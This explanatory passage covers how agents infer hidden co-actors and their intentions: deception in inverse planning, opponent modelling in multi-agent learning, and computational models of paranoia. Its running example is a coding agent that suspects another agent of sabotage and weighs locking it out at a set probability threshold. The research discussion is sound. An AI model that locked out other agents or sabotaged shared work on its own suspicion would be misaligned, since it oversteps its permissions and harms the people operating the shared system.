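An actor who expects an investigation can choose which traces to leave. Teo, Wu and colleagues, in *Leave a trace*, studied this with a stolen snack. Two roommates start in different places, one of them takes a snack from the fridge, and the thief drops crumbs somewhere on the way back. A naive thief takes the shortest path, and a naive detective assumes as much. A sophisticated thief predicts what the naive detective will conclude and chooses a path with a low value of

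w × length of the path + (1 − w) × probability of an accusation

where w says how much the thief cares about a short walk. The thief may take a detour past the other roommate's door, so that the crumbs point to the wrong person. A sophisticated detective allows for this.

In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths for the roommates. Those who had to avoid getting caught drew return paths about two squares longer than the others', but their paths to the fridge were about the same length, since there were no crumbs to drop yet. In a second experiment, another 100 people acted as detectives. Those who knew that the thief might be trying to mislead them were less certain of their judgments. The model predicts this, but Teo and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as that a warning about deception may simply make people more hesitant. The researchers conclude that people are good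 at planning deception but struggle to reason about someone else's.

An observer that thinks any trace might be a trick can explain whatever it finds by a hostile goal (see "When does reasoning about hidden intentions become paranoia?"). One safeguard, which also applies to an agent that hides by acting like a mechanism, is to consider how much an enemy would have to sacrifice to carry out the trick.

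### Three reasons to restore the 4

The number of workers on the server has twice gone back to 4. Suppose the login records now rule out the coding agent's own script and every automatic process, but contain no evidence about motives. The earlier probabilities of 21% for a hostile agent and 5% for a neutral one then rise proportionally, to about 80% and 20%.

A neutral agent could have either of two reasons for restoring the old value. It might be undoing any unapproved change to keep the service stable. Or it might have a conflicting task, such as a large calculation that needs the memory the extra workers use. Suppose each reason has a probability of 10%. An agent with either reason would restore the 4 as reliably as an attacker would, so the coding agent needs traces that only one or two of the three would leave.

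The first is what the co-actor left untouched. The coding agent had also changed a logging setting and saved a half-finished script in the same directory. An agent protecting stability would probably have restored the logging setting too. An attacker would probably have targeted the script, which had taken hours to write. An agent that needs memory has no reason to touch either, and neither has changed. As with the vase, this is evidence only if the co-actor could have done damage, and here it had access to the whole directory.

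The second is timing, since both reversions came just after the server had run short of memory rather than soon after the coding agent's edits. The third is the commit message, a short note that programmers attach to a change when they save it to a project's history. This one says that the service was using too much memory.

| | Protecting stability | Conflicting task | Attacking the coding agent |
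|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Likelihood of leaving the other work untouched | 15% | 90% | 20% |
| Posterior | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Likelihood of acting when memory ran short | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Posterior | 2% | 76% | 22% |
| Likelihood of such a message | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Posterior | under 1% | 93% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that, for each goal, the three traces are independent. The initial probability of an attack meets the 67% threshold for locking the other party out, but the untouched files alone bring it below that. The final probability is 7%, which still justifies keeping backups.

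An attacker can fake some of these traces more easily than others. Writing a false commit message takes seconds. If an attacker is as likely as an honest agent to write this one, the message isn't evidence against an attack, and the probability of an attack stays at about 23%. Leaving the files untouched is harder for an attacker because it has to give up the damage it came to do, although a patient attacker might wait and do it later.

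The coding agent can also run a test by changing the circumstances itself, for example by lowering the number of workers to 2. An agent protecting stability would set it back to 4, while one that needs memory would leave it at 2. The test is less useful for recognizing an attacker, who might undo the change out of spite or leave it because it slows the service down.

Unlike the other two, an attacker has a goal that depends on someone else's goal. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such goals, so that an observer can infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. A hindering agent's actions depend on what its victim wants, so an enemy would have a reason to follow the coding agent to its next task.

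## How do learning systems model co-actors they cannot observe?

Inverse planning relies on a description of how agents choose their actions, which people usually have to write by hand. Many machine learning systems instead learn the effects of their own actions from experience. If such a system cannot represent a co-actor, it attributes the co-actor's effects to the environment, so the environment seems to change whenever the co-actor changes its behavior.

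### When the rules seem to change

Suppose a learner takes action a in state s while a co-actor takes action b. The learner doesn't see b, so it can only learn how probable each next state s′ is on average:

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum over all b of π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π is the co-actor's policy, and the last factor describes how the environment responds to the two actions together. If π changes, the probabilities on the left change too, even though the environment works as before. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that the rules linking an agent's actions to outcomes change over time.

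On the shared server, the coding agent can get its 8 workers either by editing the main configuration file or by adding a new file that overrides it. Suppose that each day a co-actor either restores the main file or deletes files it doesn't recognize. The table gives the probability that the coding agent's change survives the day.

| Coding agent's action | Co-actor restores the main file | Co-actor deletes unknown files |
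|---|---|---|
| Edit the main file | 10% | 90% |
| Add a new file | 80% | 20% |

At first the co-actor restores the main file on 80% of days. An edit to the main file then survives with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%, and a new file with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The coding agent tries both methods many times, learns these rates and settles on new files. Then the co-actor starts restoring the main file on only 30% of days. The survival rates become 66% for an edit to the main file and 38% for a new file. Editing the main file is now the better method, even though the numbers in the table have not changed.

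A coding agent that only averages its results may never notice, because its estimate for new files will fall toward 38%. That is still higher than the 26% it has stored for the main file, so it has no reason to try the main file again.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) explains that ordinary learning algorithms are sufficient when a co-actor never changes its policy, and that the learner can then find its best response without knowing the co-actor exists. The problem is hardest when both agents learn, because each one's adjustments change the environment that the other is trying to learn.

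### Ignore, relearn or model

An agent can keep treating the co-actor as part of the environment, perhaps giving more weight to recent results. It can watch for shifts and relearn after each one. Or it can build a model that predicts the co-actor's behavior, goals or beliefs, which is called opponent modeling even when the other agent is a partner. The most elaborate methods in the survey assume that the other agent is modeling the learner too (see "When does reasoning about hidden intentions become paranoia?").

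In the server example, a model of the co-actor lets the coding agent switch methods without trying the main file again. Let p be the share of days on which the co-actor restores the main file. A new file survives with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, so when this rate falls to 38%, the agent can work out that p is now 0.3 and that an edit to the main file would survive 66% of the time. To do this, the agent has to know the table, and therefore that there is a co-actor and what it can do.

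Other algorithms, such as Minimax-Q (1994), assume that the opponent is trying to minimize the learner's reward. A coding agent that reasoned this way would edit the main file with probability 3/7 and add a new file with probability 4/7 each day. Its change would then survive 50% of the time whatever the co-actor did. This guarantee is useful against an enemy, but if the co-actor has no interest in the coding agent and just restores the main file on 80% of days, treating it as an enemy lowers the survival rate from 68% to 50%.

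### Noticing that an opponent has changed

Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, describe DriftER, an algorithm that relearns when its predictions go wrong:

1. It explores for a fixed number of steps and learns how the environment responds, treating the opponent as part of it.
2. It calculates the best policy for that environment and follows it, while still exploring occasionally.
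3. At every step it predicts the next state, records whether it was right, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate.
4. If the upper end of that interval rises for several steps in a row, it starts learning again.

A wrong prediction generally raises the upper end and a right one lowers it, so in practice the alarm follows an unbroken run of errors. If an unchanged opponent causes an error in 10% of steps, any three given steps have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being errors, and three errors in a row would happen by chance about nine times in 10,000 steps. An agent that works for a long time would therefore need to wait for a run longer than three. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that a long enough run indicates a real switch with high probability, provided that the opponent doesn't switch while DriftER is still learning.

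DriftER's designers have to specify which features of the situation the opponent's strategy depends on. DriftER's alarm shows only that predictions have become worse, so on the server, a software update could set it off just as a change in a co-actor's habits could.

Starting again also discards learning that would be useful if the opponent returned to an old strategy. BPR+, the algorithm in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), therefore keeps a library of opponent strategies, each with the best policy against it. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each stored strategy from the rewards it receives. It never lets a probability fall to zero, so it can recognize a strategy that comes back. If its recent rewards have been improbable under every stored strategy for several rounds, it treats the opponent's strategy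 as new, explores to learn it, and adds it to the library.

The researchers tested BPR+ in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The opponent used three strategies. "Bully" always defects, "tit-for-tat" starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and "Pavlov" cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. When the opponent changed from tit-for-tat to Bully halfway through a 100-round game, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds, while an earlier algorithm took more than 30.

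The opposite change, from Bully to tit-for-tat, was much harder to detect. The best policy against Bully is to defect every time, and tit-for-tat responds to those defections by defecting, so a learner that keeps defecting sees no difference. BPR+ avoids this through "drift exploration", in which it continues to try other moves, more often when its recent rewards are low. The table shows average points per round.

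| Opponent's switch | Player that knows the strategy | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Average of six switches | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 |

Without exploration, the learner kept defecting against a partner that would have cooperated. It had been right about the opponent at first, but its own defense then produced the hostile behavior it expected. Making an occasional friendly move lost the learner little by comparison, 0.05 points per round when the opponent had in fact turned hostile. A coding agent that has locked out another agent faces the same problem, because it can no longer observe whether the other agent would now leave its work alone.

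BPR+ could also learn new opponent strategies. In one test, the opponent switched at round 100 to Bully, a strategy missing from BPR+'s library. BPR+ had learned a good response by about round 160, and when the opponent returned to Bully at round 300, BPR+ recognized it in about 3 rounds. The test had exactly one opponent, and BPR+ had a list of that opponent's possible moves from the start.

### Beliefs about types of behavior

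Sixty rounds of exploration could disrupt a server that people are using. An agent can learn faster if it starts with a list of plausible behaviors. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) calls each behavior a type, which is a complete rule that gives the probability of every possible action after any history. Each time the other agent acts, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each type.

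A type can have adjustable numbers, or parameters. "Restores the 4 when free memory falls below x" is one type with one parameter, x. If the coding agent assumed that x was 10% and the co-actor acted at 15%, the agent would treat the action as impossible under that type and rule out the correct type because of a wrong number. Albrecht and Stone's method therefore keeps a separate parameter estimate for each type and revises some of these estimates after every action, before it updates its beliefs about the types. It also gives a very small probability, rather than zero, to actions that a type permits only with other parameter values.

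Revising every type's parameters takes a lot of computing time. The method can instead revise only some types, for example by picking them at random in proportion to their current probability. In a game where agents with different skill levels had to collect items together, revising a single type after each action was enough for good performance.

The observer in this method knows another agent is present and sees what it did at each step. It has all the information the other agent uses to make decisions, and the true type is on its list. The coding agent meets none of these conditions reliably. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, explicitly leaves out the task of inferring another agent's actions from changes in the environment and assumes the observer has some way to do this. For an agent that finds only traces, much of the difficulty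 is in inferring those actions.

A list without the true type can still be useful. The survey describes experiments in which agents cooperated well as long as the list contained a similar enough type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) analyzes when an agent can complete its task even though its types are wrong. But as with the list of causes on the server, the agent can't tell from the probabilities that the right answer is missing. Albrecht and Stone therefore describe statistical tests that check a model against the observed actions. If the agent keeps rejecting its model, it can try another way of learning or fall back on minimax. With minimax, it would treat the other agent as an enemy because it couldn't model that agent, even though it had found no evidence of hostility.

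### Learning what agents are like

Someone has to write the list of types or collect it from earlier encounters. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network, the ToMnet, to learn on its own how the agents in a population differ. Its "character net" summarizes an agent's behavior in past episodes, and its "mental state net" summarizes the agent's behavior so far in the current one. A "prediction net" uses both summaries to predict the agent's next move and which object it will end up taking. After training on many different agents, the ToMnet can make good predictions about a new one from very little evidence.

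The simplest agents chose among five moves at random, and each agent had its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents made almost the same move every time, while in another their moves varied much more. If an observer sees an agent go left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 96% that it will go left next time in the first population, and 25% in the second. The ToMnet learned to approximate such calculations, and it predicted new agents better if they came from the population it had trained on. An observer's conclusions from a single trace therefore depend heavily on the agents it has met before. By the same reasoning, a system trained mostly among saboteurs would readily infer sabotage when it observed other agents.

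In a harder test, the ToMnet observed agents that had learned to move around mazes. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones without being told which kind each was. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that followed walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left.

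Rabinowitz and colleagues also had objects in the maze occasionally swap places while an agent wasn't looking, so that the agent acted on a false belief. The ToMnet passed their version of the Sally-Anne test, in which children predict where someone will look for an object that another person has moved. It could do this because it observed the whole maze and everything the agent did. Each maze contained one agent, so the ToMnet never had to infer whether an agent was present or which changes the agent had caused.

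*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) introduced LIAM, a method that removes the need to see the other agent once training is over. An encoder compresses the learner's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from these numbers. The encoder therefore has to pick out whatever the learner's experience reveals about the other agent. After training, the learner uses the encoder alone.

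LIAM comes closer to the coding agent's situation, but it needs the other agent's records during training. A company could collect these by running two coding agents on a test server and saving both logs. The trained system would then model the kind of co-actor in those logs, and it would have learned to expect one. *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (2023) criticized most earlier work for assuming constant access to the opponent's states or observations. Its model predicts an adversary's position from occasional sightings and allows for several possible positions at once, because the adversary may have unknown preferences or be trying to evade pursuit.

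### Opponents in the fog

Modeling an unseen opponent isn't always worthwhile. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied this in a game where two agents race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. A learner sees only the squares within a certain distance and can't see through walls. A neural network uses the learner's past observations to map where the opponent is probably heading, and the learner takes this map into account when choosing a move.

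Petran and Edelkamp trained the prediction network on finished games. When the opponent reached food, they labeled that square as its goal for the preceding moves. They had to train this network before the rest of the system. Otherwise, its first maps were little better than noise, so the learner stopped using them and rarely started again.

The learner saw only two squares in each direction on a map with 7 scattered food items, of which each player could expect to collect 3.5. It collected 3.33 items on average with the opponent model's predictions, while a learner without them collected 2.69. When the researchers blanked out the predictions after training, the first learner's average fell to 2.23. With a view of five squares, blanking them out reduced the average only from 3.50 to 3.02, so the learner depended on the predictions more when it could see less. Part of the drop may have occurred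 because a blank map was also an unfamiliar input. These figures come from versions that trained well, and each averages only three training runs. In versions that were harder to train, the opponent model's main benefit was preventing training from failing.

The predictions made little difference where food was plentiful, because a player who lost one item could quickly get another. They also gave no clear advantage against an opponent that saw the whole map and went for the food nearest the learner. Petran and Edelkamp explain that an ordinary competitor's goal is an unknown fact about the environment, whereas this opponent's goal depends on the learner, which already knows its own plans. Similarly, a coding agent that knows another agent is targeting its work could predict much of what that agent will do, so it would gain most from finding out whether it is a target.

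The hostile opponent gave up roughly 2.2 of its own items to deprive the learner of about one. This is only one game, but it suggests that an agent with its own task seldom has a reason to obstruct others when there is enough for everyone.

The learner was given at the start the number of opponents (one) and that opponent's starting position, but it had to infer the opponent's destination.

### Looking for a partner inside the network

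A learner might also form a model of its partner without being designed to. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports a small experiment in which two agents had to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors without colliding. The first agent could watch the second but wasn't told which corridor it was heading for. The experimenter then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the second agent's corridor from the first agent's internal activity. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344 at the start, which is about chance, to 0.903 after five steps.

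The probe could predict the second agent's corridor from the first agent's internal activity, but the first agent may not have used that information. When the experimenter changed the activity to represent a different corridor, the first agent's immediate choices shifted slightly and its longer-term behavior stayed the same. After five steps, the second agent may also have been so close to its corridor that the probe was detecting its position, not its intention. Both agents ran on the same network, so the probe's findings could also reflect how the first agent represented its own plans. Petran and Edelkamp's result is better evidence that an agent acts on a model of another, because removing the predictions clearly changed the learner's performance.

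### An unknown number of partners

Every learner discussed so far has had a fixed number of co-actors. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) studies teams whose members come and go without notice. In ad hoc teamwork, the learner has never trained with its partners and has no agreement with them about how to work together.

Rahman and colleagues' method uses one model to predict what each teammate will do and another to estimate the value of each combination of the team's actions. To evaluate one of its own actions, the learner averages over what the others might do, giving more weight to likelier combinations. Both models are graph neural networks, which treat each agent as a point in a network and apply the same calculations to every point, so they can handle a change from three teammates to five without retraining. The researchers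 found that their learner adapted well to changing teams and significantly outperformed several alternatives.

A later and fuller account, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), shows that the method can learn the best policy when everything is observable. In that case, the learner can see how many teammates there are now, though it doesn't know in advance how many there will be. A list of running processes might give a coding agent similar information, but the agent couldn't tell from one altered configuration file whether to add one point to the network, several or none.

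### The grain of truth problem

An agent with unlimited data and computing power may still fail to learn what another agent will do if its hypotheses don't include the true explanation. In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will come to predict one another correctly if, as Albrecht and Stone summarize the condition, each player gives a positive probability to everything that really has a positive probability of happening. The players' behavior then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

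A player can meet the condition with a "grain of truth", which means giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other player actually uses. This is easy if the other player follows a simple rule, but hard if both players are learning about each other.

Suppose the coding agent believes that the co-actor restores the main file on a fixed share of days, and estimates that share by counting. The co-actor, which wants 4 workers, counts how often the coding agent edits the file. Both change their behavior as they count, so neither acts on a fixed share of days, and both are wrong about the other from the beginning. The coding agent could add "the co-actor counts and responds" to its hypotheses. But its best response to such a co-actor is to establish a habit and then break it, and a co-actor that expects the coding agent only to count hasn't considered that strategy. Each time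 one side extends its hypotheses, its best strategy may become one that the other side's hypotheses don't include.

An agent that considers every possible computer program still has this problem. To weigh all programs exactly, it would have to know which of them run forever without producing a result, and no program can determine that in general. The ideal agent would therefore not be a program, so two such agents would be missing from each other's hypotheses.

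*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions such as "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than q?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could therefore check whether its own output will be 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly q. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed.

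Leike and colleagues considered the class of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle could produce. They proved that this class contains the ideal Bayesian agents that use the class as their hypotheses. Each agent can therefore give some probability to the other as it really is, including the other's reasoning about it. The hypotheses describe whole environments, which may or may not contain other agents, so an agent doesn't need to be told that others are present. The practical methods for modeling a particular opponent or teammate all need this information. No real computer can run a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that computable approximations exist.

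An agent can act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In an unknown environment, an ideal Bayesian agent may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief, like the coding agent that never went back to the main file. Leike and colleagues' convergence result therefore applies to agents that explore enough. One way to explore enough is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

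*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) extended this to any game that a computer could run, even if the players don't know its rules. The strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can approach them by repeatedly revising its answer until it settles on the right one. There is no general way to tell when the program has settled, so an agent that had to act by a deadline could still be using a wrong answer.

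These convergence results don't imply that the agents will cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whether two Thompson samplers reach that equilibrium depends on their priors and on chance.

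## When does reasoning about hidden intentions become paranoia?

Suspicion becomes paranoia when someone believes that others intend harm more strongly than the evidence supports. Mild forms are common. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of more than 7,000 people in which nearly 20% had believed at times in the past year that people were against them. About 8% felt that people had intentionally acted to harm them. The extreme form is the persecutory delusion, a firm but false belief that others are trying to harm the person who holds it. According to *A counterweight model for understanding and treating persecutory delusions*, everyone has to decide whom to trust, and paranoia results when these decisions lean too far toward mistrust.

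The strength of a suspicion doesn't show whether it is paranoid. Suppose two coding agents, on different servers, each twice see the number of workers return to 4. On the first server, the company has traced earlier reversions and found a hostile agent behind 20% of them. Two reversions multiply the odds of hostility by about 13, so the first agent should now put the probability of a hostile agent at 76%. On the second server the true rate is 2%, but the agent there also starts at 20%, without good reason. It updates correctly too, but because of its unfounded prior it reaches 76% when the evidence supports only 21%.

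Two agents can also share a prior and disagree because they expect an enemy to behave differently. Suppose both put the probability of an enemy at 21%, then add the new settings file as a probe, and the file survives. The first agent expected an enemy to remove it 60% of the time, so its suspicion drops to 10%. The second expected an enemy to leave the file alone in order to pass for an automatic process, so its suspicion stays at 21%. The second agent's response is reasonable if such enemies are common. But it would be unreasonable for it to also treat the file's removal as proof of an enemy, because if one result of a test makes hostility more probable, the other has to make it less probable.

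### Beliefs about beliefs

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) argues that paranoia may come from imagining other people as too clever. In the paper's example, you wave to a friend in the street and the friend doesn't wave back. Perhaps the friend didn't see you, or saw you and chose to ignore you, or followed you to this street, planning to upset you by pretending not to see you. From first to last, these explanations assume that the friend was thinking more and more about you.

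Mentalizing depth is the number of levels in an agent's reasoning about other agents' minds. A level −1 agent has no model of others and only reacts to what they do. A level 0 agent works out what a level −1 agent wants. A level 1 agent reasons about what a level 0 agent believes about it, and a level 2 agent reasons about a level 1 agent's reasoning.

Alon and colleagues model this with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. In the ordinary version, an agent that can't fully observe the state assigns a probability to each possible state and chooses actions by their expected long-term reward. The interactive version, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, adds the other agent's "type" to the hidden state. A type consists of what the other agent wants and believes, which can include beliefs about the first agent. After each action by the other agent, the first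 agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each type.

At level 0, inferring the other agent's type is inverse planning, since the types differ only in what that agent wants. At level 1, the agent also has to track how its own actions change the other's beliefs, and it can use the same calculation to understand the other agent or to choose actions that will mislead it.

### Twelve rounds of offers

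The simulated agents played a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The sender wants to give away little, but the receiver may refuse an offer that is too low.

The game has three kinds of sender. A random sender makes any offer with equal probability and ignores the responses. A simple sender (level −1) starts by offering nothing, raises its offer when the receiver refuses and lowers it when the receiver accepts. A strategic sender (level 1) predicts how a receiver will interpret its offers. Each simple or strategic sender insists on keeping at least 0.1 or at least 0.5. The receivers are either shallow (level 0) or deep (level 2), and each wants at least 0 or at least 0.35. Alon and colleagues ran each pairing 20 times from different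 random starting points and averaged the results.

A shallow receiver can usually identify a random sender from its first offer. All the non-random agents choose by the noisily rational rule from inverse planning, with a β of 100, so they rarely make mistakes. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that offers come in steps of 0.1. A simple sender is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely to open with 0.1 than with 0, while a random sender opens with 0.1 one time in 11. If the receiver initially considers the random sender and the two versions of the simple sender equally probable, an opening offer of 0.1 raises the probability of a random sender to 99.9%.

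The receiver holds out for better offers if it believes the sender is simple, but accepts anything above its minimum if it believes the sender is random, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer. A strategic sender exploits this by opening with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which leads the shallow receiver to decide that the offers are random. The sender then offers the bare minimum for the rest of the game. The receiver never becomes suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to produce a row of identical low offers as any other particular sequence.

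The deep receiver expects this trick. It refuses low offers as if its minimum were the higher value, 0.35, which pressures the more demanding strategic sender into offering more. Its suspicion is justified and reduces the sender's advantage.

### Honest play that looks like a trick

A deep receiver goes wrong when its partner is less sophisticated than it assumes. Suppose a random sender opens with 0.3, and the receiver gives equal prior probability to a random sender and two versions of the strategic sender. Assume for simplicity that a strategic sender opens with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 equally often. The receiver's probability that this sender is strategic then rises from 67% to 85%. The next offer happens to be 0.1. A strategic sender would probably drop to the minimum here, say with probability 90%, while a random one makes this offer one time in 11. The receiver is now 98% sure that a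 strategic sender is deceiving it, although the sender chose both offers at random.

An offer of 0.8 would clear the sender of suspicion, since a cheat would have no reason to be so generous. In the simulations, the deep receiver needed 5 rounds on average to recognize a random sender, while the shallow receiver needed 2, but this delay did the deep receiver little harm.

The deep receiver lost much more against a simple sender. A strategic sender pretending to be random doesn't open by offering nothing, so the simple sender's low offers don't match the deception the receiver expects. Because the only other kind of sender it considers is a random one, it concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them. But a simple sender improves its offers only after a refusal, so the offers stay low and the receiver never learns that it could have influenced them.

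| Sender | Receiver | What the receiver concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Shallow | The sender is simple (correct) | Refuses until offers improve |
| Strategic | Shallow | The sender is random (wrong) | Accepts low offers |
| Strategic | Deep | The sender is strategic (correct) | Refuses and gets better offers |
| Random | Deep | The sender may be strategic, then random | Loses little |
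| Simple | Deep | The sender is random (wrong) | Accepts low offers |

By a rough calculation, the last mistake can leave a deep receiver with less than half of what a shallow one earns. If a shallow receiver refuses for six rounds and then accepts 0.5 in each of the other six, it earns 3 units. A deep receiver that accepts 0.1 in all 12 rounds earns 1.2.

This harmful mistake doesn't look much like paranoia. The deep receiver comes to believe that its partner is random rather than malicious, and it becomes docile. Alon and colleagues call its behavior a form of helplessness. The receiver's false suspicion of the random sender is closer to paranoia, but that suspicion fades within a few rounds. The harmful mistake does resemble persecutory delusions in that the receiver's behavior protects its belief from contrary evidence.

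The receiver fails to recognize simple senders because its hypotheses don't include them, not merely because it reasons deeply. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the model. They suggest letting an agent assign probabilities to partners at several levels, or reduce its depth of reasoning once a partner turns out not to be deceptive. The first remedy would require more computation, but a deep receiver that also considered simple senders could learn that refusing works.

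The researchers then made the agents' choices much noisier. The deep receiver now mistook a random sender for a strategic one that was acting erratically, and it saw no malice in the offers. From one game at two levels of noise, Alon and colleagues conclude that an agent forms false beliefs about malice only if it sees ambiguous behavior and takes it to be intentional.

### Too much theory of mind or too little?

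Psychologists have often suggested that poor theory of mind, or difficulty working out what others think, contributes to psychosis, and people with persecutory delusions do tend to blame bad events on other people's malice. Alon and colleagues propose nearly the opposite explanation, that paranoid people may apply strategic reasoning to people who aren't being strategic.

The two views make different predictions about the ultimatum game. If paranoid people generally have trouble understanding others, they should do badly against a deceptive sender, where theory of mind matters most. If they instead reason too deeply, they should do as well as anyone against a deceptive sender and worse against a simple one. Alon and colleagues propose to test this by having people play at least 12 rounds against each of several computerized partners. They expect patients with persecutory delusions to make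 the same errors as other people with high paranoia, only more often and more rigidly.

Studies of people don't settle when reasoning about hidden intentions becomes paranoia. In *Two Sides of Theory of Mind*, patients with paranoid schizophrenia watched animations of moving shapes. They saw random movements as less random than healthy participants did, which suggests too much mentalizing (inferring others' mental states). But they also gave fewer and less accurate interpretations of shapes that were meant to be interacting, which suggests too little. The review *How does insecure attachment lead to paranoia?* found no association between mentalizing and paranoia in the few relevant studies, but those studies were too small to rule one out and included only people in the early stages of psychosis.

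### Cards that change without warning

Reed and colleagues looked for the origin of paranoia using a task without a partner. Participants chose among three decks of cards 160 times, winning 100 points or losing 50 each time. At first the decks won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Participants knew that the best deck might change. It changed after each break and whenever they had chosen it in nine out of ten consecutive turns. Halfway through the laboratory version, the winning rates also changed without warning to 80%, 40% and 20%, which made the decks harder to tell apart.

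It is hard to tell bad luck from a real change. Suppose someone who has been winning with the 90% deck loses once. A loss is nine times as likely if the deck has become the 10% deck. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance of such a change should now put it at 16%, while someone who started at 20% should put it at 69%. A person who expects the world to be volatile, with rules that change often, will therefore see many changes that haven't happened.

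Eleven of the 32 people in the laboratory scored high on a paranoia questionnaire. This group chose the best deck consistently enough to trigger an average of 2.5 changes, compared with 4.8 for the others. Reed and colleagues then tested 307 people online, 73 of them with high paranoia, on four versions of the task. The high-paranoia group switched decks after 12% of wins, compared with 6% for the low-paranoia group. The groups behaved about the same after losses.

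This pattern doesn't follow from the simple calculation above. Even someone who thought a change was 20% likely before a win should think it only about 3% likely afterward, and so should stay with the deck. Reed and colleagues explain the switching with a model in which people choose more randomly when they believe the world is volatile. According to the model, people with high paranoia started out expecting more volatility and revised their beliefs about the decks more when they thought something had changed.

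The second finding is more reliable because it held up when the researchers controlled for demographics, mental health and cognitive ability, whereas the expectation of volatility became statistically uncertain. Both effects were clearest online among the 72 people whose decks became harder to tell apart halfway through. The researchers also simulated choices from each person's estimated settings and tried to recover the settings from those choices. For sensitivity to change, the original and recovered values correlated at only 0.31. For the expectation of volatility, the correlation was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. The switching after wins is therefore better established than any explanation of it based on volatility.

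Reed and colleagues also reanalyzed data from rats that had chosen among three openings for sugar pellets. Methamphetamine often causes paranoia in people, and the seven rats that had received it over several weeks left rewarding openings more often than the ten that had received salt water. Fitting the model to the methamphetamine group's choices produced settings similar to those of paranoid people. But these rats kept returning to openings after getting nothing, which the people didn't do. The rat data suggest that a drug can disturb this kind of learning in an animal with little social life, but they don't show that the rats felt persecuted.

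Reed and colleagues link their card experiment to beliefs about persecution by suggesting that an enemy offers a ready explanation for an unpredictable world. The experiment didn't test this link, because participants didn't have to name an enemy.

### Harmful or merely selfish

If paranoia came only from a general learning problem, it should affect all judgments about other people's motives in the same way. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis, 2022) tested this with 693 people with no psychiatric diagnosis. In each of 20 rounds, a partner received 10 points and either split them equally or kept them all. After each round, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the partner wanted to reduce the participant's bonus (harmful intent) and how much the partner wanted to earn for themselves (self-interest).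 Halfway through, a mostly fair partner became mostly unfair, or the reverse.

A partner who keeps all the points could be motivated by harmful intent or self-interest, but people with higher paranoia scores gave higher ratings only for harmful intent. They also changed those ratings less when the partner changed. After controlling for age, sex, cognitive ability and understanding of the task, the association with paranoia was 0.10 for harmful intent and −0.01 for self-interest. These effects are small and concern ordinary variation in paranoia, not delusions.

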